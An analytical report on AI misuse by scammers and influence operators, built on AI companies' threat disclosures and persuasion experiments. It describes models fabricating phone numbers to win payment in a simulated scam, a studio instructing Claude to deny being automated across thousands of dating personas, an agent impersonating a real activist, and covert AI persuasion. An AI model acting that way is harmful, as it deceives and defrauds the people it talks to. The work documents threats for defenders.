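By Herley's inequality, if a conversation costs 1.5 cents and the gain is $35, talking to everyone is profitable when more than about one person in 2,300 pays. If a human conversation cost $5, more than one in eight would have to pay.

The simulated buyers' willingness to pay is a poor guide to real people's, because the buyers were instructed to want the furniture and their instructions mentioned a simulation. Real conversations would also tend to run longer, since the typical simulated buyer who paid did so by the third turn. But even a conversation 20 times as expensive would cost only 30 cents.

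The experiment also suggests that AI might win over some of the sceptics whom Herley's scammers would rather avoid. One type of buyer refused to pay a stranger without some sign of a real, findable person. These buyers paid in 21 per cent of the conversations in which the seller played along, compared with 87 to 92 per cent for the other types. Some models persuaded these buyers by inventing an identity. Kimi, an open-weight Chinese model, made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and was paid in all 16.

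A scammer risks more than the cost of the conversation. Squire notes that a real scam also needs a listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest in which both sides use AI. Some of the scammer's targets are decoys run by defenders to identify the scammer's mule accounts. The scammer must eventually reveal an account to get paid, and if the target is a decoy, it will report the account. After every message, the scammer updates the probability that the target is genuine and decides whether to continue, probe or leave.

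In their simulations, the scammer lost money on average once decoys reached 55 to 60 per cent of targets. As decoys rose from 5 to 80 per cent of targets, the share of conversations the scammer abandoned rose from under 1 per cent to 78 per cent. So a scammer with cheap AI still screens people, but during the conversation, to protect scarce accounts.

Satyam and colleagues present the threshold as a property of their model, not a forecast, and one assumption probably makes it too low. In the model, the scammer loses 5 units for every turn spent on a decoy and gains 100 for a successful payment. Squire's entire conversations cost about 0.02 per cent of the $70 fee. If computing were the scammer's only expense, defenders would need a far larger share of decoys to make scamming unprofitable. The more realistic cost is the loss of burned accounts, which a second version of the model tracks by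 giving the scammer 50 mule accounts and no replacements.

Once AI can hold the conversations, scammers therefore have one less reason to send an absurd email, but they gain from dropping it only if the next stage can handle more successes. In the invented fraud, after AI has raised capacity to 2,000 conversations a day, the ordinary message and the ridiculous one both yield 16 successes a day, because cash-out can handle no more. If the scammer could cash out 100 payments a day, the ordinary message would yield 40 and the ridiculous one would still yield 16.

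### Where the method breaks down

The formulas treat the stages as a fixed sequence with fixed capacities, but operators can change both. A scammer whose staff no longer have to chat can set them to recruiting mules, and one who is short of mules can ask victims to pay in cryptocurrency. Operators may also be able to buy capacity over a year that they can't add this week, so the method predicts a measure's immediate effect better than its lasting one. Pass rates can also fall as volume rises, because an operator who sends ten times as many messages may trigger filters or use up the people most likely to reply.

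Usually no single defender has all the numbers, either. Even a company with a clear view of one stage sees only how many cases an operator handled, not how many the operator could have handled. A queue in front of a stage, such as a pile of unsold passwords, and idle capacity after it are good signs of a bottleneck, but internal records are better evidence. The "Date Bait" scammers' status reports, for example, might show whether men were waiting for a reply.

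Rough estimates are sometimes enough to identify the bottleneck. In the invented fraud, before the operator adopts AI, conversation is the bottleneck as long as the operator can send more than 20,000 messages and cash out more than ten payments a day. An investigator who is confident of those two minimums does not need the exact figures. If the plausible ranges for the stages' capacities overlap, the bottleneck is unknown.

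The more basic problem with influence operations is that it is unclear what counts as a success. If success means publishing an article, a tool that doubles writing speed may double output. If it means reaching a genuine reader, the same tool adds nothing for an operator whose accounts have no followers. If it means changing a mind, the calculation needs the share of readers whom an article persuades, which investigators seldom know. The operator may not know it either, and a contractor paid by the post has little reason to measure it.

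Easily counted units can mislead analysts about which stage limits a campaign. An analyst who counted the inflated views of Doppelgänger, which ran imitation news sites, would have thought its distribution was working well. The Breakout Scale is more useful for comparing operations, but its six categories are only ranks, so an analyst cannot multiply them by a pass rate or divide a budget by them.

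## At which stages do operators use AI?

Defenders need to see operators at work to find out which stages AI has made easier. The EEAS found AI techniques in 27 per cent of incidents in 2025, but that figure is based on published websites and posts, so it would not include an operator who used a chatbot only to choose targets or write a report for a client. AI companies can see such uses because operators type their plans, drafts and problems into the companies' models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from what those companies publish about accounts they have banned.

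### From the middle of the chain outwards

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), which drew on more than 20 cases from that year, found that operators mostly used OpenAI's models in the middle of a campaign, after obtaining internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before publishing posts or releasing malware. For example, an influence operation called A2Z had a model write biographies for its fake accounts, and a spam network called Bet Bot gave its accounts AI-generated faces.

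This finding depended partly on what the models could do. A chatbot of 2024 could write a biography but could not reliably open an account and run it. The finding also depended on who collected the evidence. An AI company does not see someone buying phone numbers in bulk, so the AI use in its records tends to fall between the purchases and the publishing.

A year later the uses were more varied. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that operators were fitting AI into work they already did rather than designing new methods around it. More operators were also using several companies' models. For example, the people behind A2Z had also used Anthropic's model, Claude, in an operation that the company had exposed.

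### Research, disguise and content

Some operators use chatbots for research much as they once used search engines. A Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Nine—emdash Line" asked ChatGPT for obscure forums in Europe, America and Southeast Asia, and for lists of common Tibetan names. The answers resembled search results, so OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT was convenient for the operators but probably gave them no new ability.

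Sorting people in bulk is a bigger change, because it is laborious by hand. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an earlier report from June with the same title, includes a Chinese operation called "Uncle Spam". Its operators wanted code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and help in working out people's affiliations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes two larger efforts:

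- A network linked to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group in exile, scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history.
- A Turkish technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform that combined census data with millions of voter records, covering all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies.

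Fraudsters do similar work. Anthropic (2025) reported on a criminal who used AI to analyse stealer logs, the data that malware copies from infected computers, and to profile the victims. Scammers very likely based in Nigeria asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy Latin Americans through advertisements, then had it check their advertisements against a platform's rules.

Operators used AI to make faces for fake accounts before ChatGPT existed, and they now use it to create entire false identities. The clearest fraud case involves applicants for remote IT jobs whose methods resembled known North Korean schemes. They wrote scripts that had ChatGPT tailor a résumé to each job advertisement and false identity, with a consistent work history and references. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns AI Is Accelerating Phishing, Malware, and Identity Fraud* reports that Microsoft found North Korean groups using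 AI to make résumés, developer portfolios and social media personas. Because OpenAI and Microsoft see different data, their agreement makes this use well supported.

Operators also have to hide their use of AI. Scammers in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers treat as a sign of machine writing. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, who produced pro-Russian material for a local radio station, told Claude to avoid its usual formatting.

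Writing and translation remain the most common uses, and the easiest to confirm, because investigators can search for the output online. In an operation called "Sneer Review", Chinese operators generated 220 comments on a TikTok video that smeared a Pakistani activist. TikTok displayed 199 comments on the video, so most of them were probably fake. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The agency rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences.

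Scammers can use AI to fake a group conversation as easily as a single message. A Cambodian scam network invited people to WhatsApp groups in which an "investment expert" chatted with half a dozen investors, some more confident than others. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese at once.

Some operators pass material from one model to another. In the Russian operation "Stop News", operators had ChatGPT turn a long Russian text into a video script. They cut the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT for a prompt for each, apparently to use in another company's video generator. Then they had ChatGPT translate the script into French for African viewers. One caption had "ces" where ChatGPT had correctly written "ses". The words sound alike, so the caption was probably transcribed from the audio and not checked by anyone with good French.

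### Code and paperwork

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) shows operators using AI at even more stages of the kill chain. It covers two campaigns from the People's Republic of China (PRC) that OpenAI disclosed in June 2026.

The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips arguing that AI data centres raised ordinary families' electricity bills. They posted these on X beside links to genuine news. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and used it to extract usernames and format data for spreadsheets.

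The operators also used ChatGPT to edit work reports. One report on Facebook recommended building believable personas around daily life, combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and keeping backup accounts. It also advised separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice they were coordinated. ChatGPT was therefore involved in planning how to survive a takedown as well as in writing the posts.

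The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and comments against American trade policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user also asked for a concept for an AI system to monitor public opinion. Most posts that OpenAI found from the two campaigns drew little or no response.

Internal documents are valuable evidence because investigators can compare an operator's description of the work with what its accounts did. A user in "Sneer Review" drafted a performance review that listed timelines, platforms and account maintenance tasks, and the accounts' behaviour closely matched it. Sales material is less reliable because a company selling its services has reason to exaggerate. For example, Comm&Sense Inc, a Philippine marketing company, used ChatGPT to write pitches and statistical analyses promoting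 its covert campaign for President Marcos.

Operators also use AI for administration. A scam centre that was very probably in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. The operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The same operator used it to score staff articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

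These uses extend beyond the middle of the chain, but in most of them a person still asks for one thing at a time. In 2025, for instance, Cambodian scammers often pasted what seemed to be a victim's message into ChatGPT and asked for the next reply in the voice of a fake expert. Someone still had to relay each message between ChatGPT and the victim.

### Campaigns that run several stages automatically

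A person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh largely automated an influence operation. A program named "fake_news_3.py" requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts from Claude. Other software turned the results into audio and video, and a second script scheduled YouTube uploads a month ahead. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. They supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and aimed the videos at the party's rural supporters with limited literacy.

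Unlike this pipeline, which follows a fixed order, an agent can decide what to do next. The MEK-linked network used a shared agent with lasting memory files that listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The agent could keep producing material without a person directing each session. In one task, it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts through a clone of his account. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were not talking to him. People still controlled what the network published, through a committee that gave approval and managers who reviewed corrections.

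The best-documented fraud case is a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. It used Claude to build the apps and to play more than 4,700 fake personas on them. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for video calls and to follow a fixed sequence of conversational stages.

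The studio used people for tasks Claude could not do. It recruited gig workers, who accounted for about a quarter of the profiles, to hold live video calls and follow users on social media. Their main job was to convince sceptical users that the app was real. Another company's model suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one. When no worker was free, the studio's software faked likes, visitors and video.

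Phishing has moved in the same direction. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic's evidence links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, built workflows in which AI researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator mainly edited the workflows' instructions. Across its recent hacking cases, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled making money from them.

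Hackers in general are moving more slowly towards using AI in live operations. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69 per cent used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and 6.5 per cent used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Between the first and second halves of the year, tool development fell by 12 per cent and searching for accounts on victims' systems rose by 8.9 per cent. Fraud and influence operators, whom this sample does not cover, may make the same change later.

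Google's investigators have seen less automation in influence campaigns. In a passage quoted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, they reported finding no successful automation in the campaigns that used Google's Gemini, and they had not found the resulting content online. Gemini's users may have been less ambitious than the people in Bangladesh or the MEK-linked network. Google's view of the wider field later changed. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift towards "industrial-scale application" of generative models by hostile operators.

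The cases also lag behind what AI can do. Apart from one case of illicitly copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Current models may therefore be able to handle some tasks that operators gave to people in these cases.

### How strong is the evidence for each stage?

The table combines influence and fraud campaigns. Its ratings are judgements of how well outsiders can check each use of AI, not how much that use helps the operator.

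| Stage | Observed use | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research on targets | Finding forums, collecting and sorting profiles, combining voter records | Good for the requests; weaker for the benefit, since a search engine could answer some of them |
| Personas and disguise | Faces, biographies, résumés, removing signs of AI | Strong: several companies report it, and investigators can inspect the profiles |
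| Content and translation | Comments, articles, images, scripts, whole group chats | Strongest: investigators have matched model output to published posts |
| Conversation | Suggested replies; thousands of automated dating personas | Strong that it happens in fraud, though the largest case comes from one company; thin for influence |
| Code and automation | Login tools, account management, scheduled uploads | Good for the code; weaker for results, which may come from an operator's own dashboard |
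| Planning and reporting | Work reports, client pitches, staff contracts, schedules | Strong for the documents; weak for the successes they claim |
| Cash-out | Bookkeeping; software for a shop selling stolen card records | Thin: AI companies rarely see the money move |

The BBS platform in Malaysia shows why code and results need separate ratings. Anthropic could see the company using Claude Code to build dashboards for about a thousand fake X accounts, and one dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for a senior official. The numbers came from the company's own software, so Anthropic could not verify them.

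### A think tank mostly outside OpenAI's view

An AI company may see only a small part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) began with accounts, very likely Russian, that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The operators generated replies to real Substack users and posts for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and asked for Russian summaries of what the channels published.

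The operators made little use of ChatGPT for the institute itself. Its website published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia, and none of its articles came from OpenAI's models. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. Other texts read like machine translations from a Slavic language. For example, Germany's "traffic-light" coalition appeared as the "Svetofor coalition", after a Slavic word for traffic light.

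Outside evidence supports the claim that the experts were not real affiliates. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that at least three people on the institute's list work or have worked at the Council, and that none had heard of the institute. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that the institute "strongly rejects" a Le Monde article based on OpenAI's findings. OpenAI could not establish how the operators in Russia were connected to the few people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

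The website suggests that the operators used AI mostly to promote plagiarized content, but the prompts alone could make the campaign look AI-written. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which means it was active on several platforms and showed some signs of a real audience. Individual posts got few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

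### Limits of the companies' records

The same problem affects every campaign that uses more than one model. In the dating fraud, Claude held the conversations, a different company's model suggested replies for the gig workers, and an image editor made the profile pictures, so each company had only part of the evidence. Even Anthropic's part looked innocent one exchange at a time, because the instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-play app. OpenAI describes much of what it investigates as a "gray zone", in which translating a text or building a website could be innocent or abusive. Its investigators therefore look for patterns across many requests, and an operator who asks only for an occasional translation will be hard to catch.

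Operators can also avoid the companies altogether by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. The developer then receives no record of their prompts. OpenAI has reported that China's "cyber special operations" favour Chinese models run this way. The two Chinese campaigns in the June 2026 report used ChatGPT anyway, despite OpenAI's ban on access from China. They may not be typical of Chinese operators, and are perhaps less careful than the ones OpenAI cannot see.

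Refusals also distort the record. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident whom the "Data Center Bandwagon" operators wanted to harass. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the operator in the Central African Republic, who attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Another operator might take a refused request to a different model. The first company would then have no evidence of the operator's AI use at that stage.

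The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as notable and novel rather than typical, so they are better evidence of what operators can do with AI than of what most operators do. An unusual campaign that failed may get more attention than a routine scam that made money. AI companies also have an incentive to present their detection as effective, though their reports include campaigns that resumed after a ban.

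Rising counts are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Zhou (2025) reported in *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in Ai-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China* that Microsoft identified more than 200 pieces of AI-generated content from state-backed operators in July 2025, over ten times as many as in July 2023. Operators were almost certainly using AI more, but Microsoft may also have become better at recognising it, and the count doesn't measure AI use in planning or research. AI companies' case files include only operators who used AI, so estimating how many campaigns depend on it at a given stage would require a sample that also includes campaigns without it.

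## Does AI remove the main limit on influence operations?

Operators use AI at nearly every stage of an influence campaign, but a campaign's output rises only if AI eases the stage that limits it. Researchers disagree about which stage that is. Some think operators lacked people to write convincing material, a gap that language models now fill. Others think operators lacked readers and credibility, which AI-generated text does little to provide. Evidence from live operations mostly supports the second view, though AI has removed a real constraint for some operators. Agents that can build a following by themselves would weaken the second view.

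### The case that labour was the limit

At its height during the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about two and a half pieces per person each week, and a current model could write the whole week's output in minutes.

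In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, which would attract more operators and favour firms that sell it as a service. They also expected campaigns to grow, and expensive tactics such as a personal conversation with each target to become affordable. Messages would improve where the writer did not know the audience's language or culture. Campaigns would also be harder to detect, because investigators had often caught them by their copied and pasted text.

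Their cost argument is simple. Suppose a person can write h posts an hour, or review r posts that a model has written, and that a share p of the model's posts is usable. If computing costs almost nothing, the model is cheaper whenever

r / h > 1 / p

If one AI-generated post in five is usable, AI saves labor only if a person can review five posts in less time than it takes to write one. For example, if a writer earns $20 an hour and produces ten posts an hour, each post costs $2 in labor. If a reviewer at the same wage reads 100 AI-generated posts an hour and keeps 20, each usable post costs $1. If nearly all the posts were usable, the cost would fall to about 20 cents.

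This calculation covers only the writing. According to Goldstein and colleagues, a propagandist also needs a way to distribute the content and a susceptible audience, and the formula does not include the cost of either.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues extended the labour argument to distribution in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in Science in 2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, work across platforms and need little human oversight. They contrast this with the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute these results partly to the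 cost and slow pace of human work, but add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures would miss.

The same figures fit the opposing view just as well, because an operation with hundreds of staff had plenty of content and most of it still reached very few people.

### The case that reach was the limit

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI increasing the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation are overblown. Their replies to these fears, as summarised in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, include that polishing a message can make it less accessible or less authentic. They also argue that AI leaves the systems for targeting individual users largely unchanged, and that personalised messages have little effect on most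 recipients because they don't pay attention to them.

After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more than AI. This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence on whether AI removes the main limit on influence operations, because AI could have doubled a small operation's audience without a noticeable change in a national vote.

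Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) examined nine operations that used AI in *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report. They found that AI increased speed and scale but that the content was poor, with broken text, stiff synthetic presenters and prompts left in published articles. Judging by engagement, few real people were interested. A Chinese-aligned network called Shadow Play had at least 30 YouTube channels with 730,000 subscribers and 120 million views between them, yet some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake.

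Engagement is an imperfect measure, since many people watch a video without commenting. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that posts from CopyCop, a Russian-linked network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, got minimal engagement, while the French agency VIGINUM judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility. Both can be true if other people spread its stories further than its own accounts did. The sample also contains only detected operations, and sloppy ones are easier to detect.

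### The Breakout Scale

The most common measure of how far an operation spreads is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The table gives the six categories, with examples that OpenAI has rated.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One platform, with no sign of spreading beyond its own community | "Tech and Tariffs" |
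| 2 | Several platforms without a breakout, or a breakout on one platform | "Data Center Bandwagon" |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", International Burke Institute |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry its material | "No Bell", "Trolling Stone" |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | |

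A "breakout" happens when material moves from the operator's own accounts or first audience into another community. The categories rank where the material ended up, not how many people saw it. "No Bell" ranks above "Fish Food" because news sites published its articles, even though one "No Bell" Facebook page had about 3,000 followers and "Fish Food" was linked to a Telegram channel with 1.4 million subscribers.

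Operators can also fake a breakout. OpenAI first rated the Russian operation "Stop News" as Category Three, largely because several British websites appeared to be its partners. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the operators had probably used technical flaws to add material to those sites without the owners' knowledge, and OpenAI lowered the rating.

The Record noted that no operation in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in May 2024, scored above Category Two. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) said its services had not significantly increased these campaigns' audiences. By February 2026, OpenAI had rated two operations at the low end of Category Four and one at the top of Category Three. AI may have contributed to the higher ratings, but they were for different operations, and the two in Category Four earned that rating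 by placing articles in news outlets.

### One prompt and six accounts

"Fish Food" describes something close to an experiment on what attracts readers. Someone used one of the ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, to generate seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, and the least successful, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Because all the tweets came from the same prompt, OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

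The tweets were not randomly assigned to accounts, so the operators may have saved the best one for their largest account. OpenAI gave follower counts only for the two extremes. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, so followers explain much of the gap but perhaps not all. The case also included no human-written tweets for comparison, so it can't show whether AI text did better or worse than the operators' usual work.

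Other factors seem to matter too. The 50 YouTube videos from "Stop News" had 255,000 views in total, ranging from 87 to 63,300 per video. They all seem to have appeared on one channel. If so, the number of subscribers cannot explain the difference, but the subject, the thumbnail or YouTube's ranking system might.

Rybar already had AI to write its posts, but it still planned to charge clients for distribution and for people on the ground. Its main ChatGPT user asked for an English translation of a list of client services, which included running X and Telegram accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. Another document proposed an election interference team, apparently in Africa, with local agents and large events. The estimated budget for the most ambitious project was up to $600,000 a year.

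The clearest case of an operation with labour and AI but almost no readers is Chinese. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers. In October 2025 the operators tried to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. OpenAI found related YouTube videos with at most four views, and the most viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. OpenAI probably did not find everything, and the operators also said they had asked Japanese influencers for support, but more writers would hardly have helped the operation.

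### "No Bell" and the invented expert

An operator without followers can reach people through a publication that already has readers. The "No Bell" operation did this using an apparently fictitious expert, Dr Manuel Godsin. His biography claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university library's catalogue or Norway's national research database. His photograph also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

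OpenAI found 53 articles online under his name. The outlets that published him included South Africa's Sunday Independent. The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States, and some covered local matters, such as a German arms manufacturer's South African subsidiary. The operation's own Facebook pages had few followers, so almost all its reach came from these news sites.

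AI helped here because an expert needs a body of work, and the operator could use it to produce long commentaries in English and revise them after feedback from a manager. One Ghanaian site published an article with its em dashes removed and its sentences garbled, which suggests that nobody edited it closely. News sites with too few staff may welcome free articles, so an operator who can produce text easily can reach more readers by supplying them.

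The method is older than language models. Goldstein and colleagues describe how Russian military intelligence ran the Inside Syria Media Center, a front website whose invented journalists got articles into sympathetic publications. An editor became suspicious after the journalists plagiarised one another. A language model removes the need to plagiarise, so editors lose one way of catching such writers. But a phone call to the University of Bergen would have exposed Godsin regardless of who wrote his articles.

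Operators can also pay for space. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes likely Chinese operators using ChatGPT to write Spanish articles for Latin American news sites. According to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), some of the articles ran as sponsored content. OpenAI could not establish how the "Trolling Stone" operation, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, got its articles into regional Argentinian news outlets. If operators pay for placement, the limit would be their advertising budget, and the text would be a minor expense.

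### What changed when operators adopted AI

The best measurement of AI's effect on a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian-linked operation. Until 20 September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from sites such as RT and The Gateway Pundit and replaced the source's name. After that, they had an OpenAI model rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could date the change because the site accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump.

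The analysis covered 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After adopting AI, the site covered a wider range of subjects and published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the change. The operators also used AI to score source articles for importance, which helped them choose stories.

Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 Americans articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, ten published before the change and ten after. People who read an article agreed with its main claim more than people who had not, and the two sets of articles were about equally persuasive. Readers also found the website equally credible. AI therefore increased output without a detectable loss of quality, as Goldstein and colleagues had forecast. The evidence covers a single outlet, so other changes there could have contributed.

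Wack and colleagues did not measure whether more people read the site. Most articles probably served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, not to attract readers. The operators placed more than a dozen invented stories among them, including one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story, which would probably put it in Category Five. AI helped the operators make the site look real, but people with followers spread the story.

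Goldstein and colleagues' forecast about hired firms also has some support. In Axios's *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the company Alethea said that generative AI had made it cheap enough for many more firms to sell such services. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found X accounts that used the same tactics as the Chinese operation "Sneer Review" to promote both pro-China and anti-China positions, and concluded that a company was probably serving several clients. With more firms selling these services, there will be more campaigns, even if none reaches many people.

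Comparisons of the whole field before and after AI are much weaker evidence. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compared tweets from a presidential debate evening in 2016 with posts from one in 2024. The share of original posts rose from 59 to 93 per cent, and retweets fell from 40 per cent to almost none. The paper also grouped posts by meaning and measured their Jaccard similarity (the number of words two posts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two). This fell from 0.99 to 0.27, so people were making the same point in different words.

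A switch by operators from copying posts to generating them would produce this pattern, but so could differences between the datasets. The 1,063 tweets from 2016 came from known Russian trolls, while the 132,923 posts from 2024 came from a general collection of election-related posts. Ordinary people write about the same event in different words, so Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, the subject of one of the largest groups of posts in the 2024 data, would have produced varied posts with no operator involved. The high similarity in 2016 came largely from retweets, which are identical by design. Cho and Yoon acknowledge that the datasets differ and do not claim that AI caused the change.

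*Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) studied accounts that its researchers had identified as coordinated around the 2024 US election. Only four of the accounts shared images that two reviewers judged to be AI-generated. This is better evidence about operators, but it covers only images, so it doesn't show how many of the accounts used AI to write.

### How persuasive is AI once people are talking to it?

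The strongest evidence that AI can influence people comes from experiments whose participants agreed to a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

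| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's additional effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

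AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, so an operator willing to invent facts might lose little persuasive effect.

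A covert operator can't easily use this advantage, because instant 300-word replies would expose an account posing as a neighbour in a Facebook group. The slowed-down AI is a better guide to what such an account could achieve. Even at that level, the operator would have the skill of an elite debater at almost no cost, in as many conversations as they can start.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people Hackenburg and colleagues reached again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

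These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid. The experiments therefore measure what happens after the operator has found someone willing to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point, noting that exposure to online content varies much more than its persuasiveness. AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did, whereas view counts for the "Fish Food" tweets differed by a factor of 2,600.

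In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change the political views of people using it for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, participants spent eight weeks with either the unmodified version or one that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The modified version raised the subject only when it fitted the conversation. At the end, some users of the unmodified version had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

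Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the problem was getting the message to people. Velez and colleagues chose a subject that comes up in conversations about work and money and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the treatment group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, and 40 per cent still never saw the argument.

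The message was also weak when people did receive it. Adjusting for people who never received it raised the estimated effect only to 0.068. The covert chatbot devoted a median of 54 words per conversation to the policy, compared with 212 in the open version. Participants still rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

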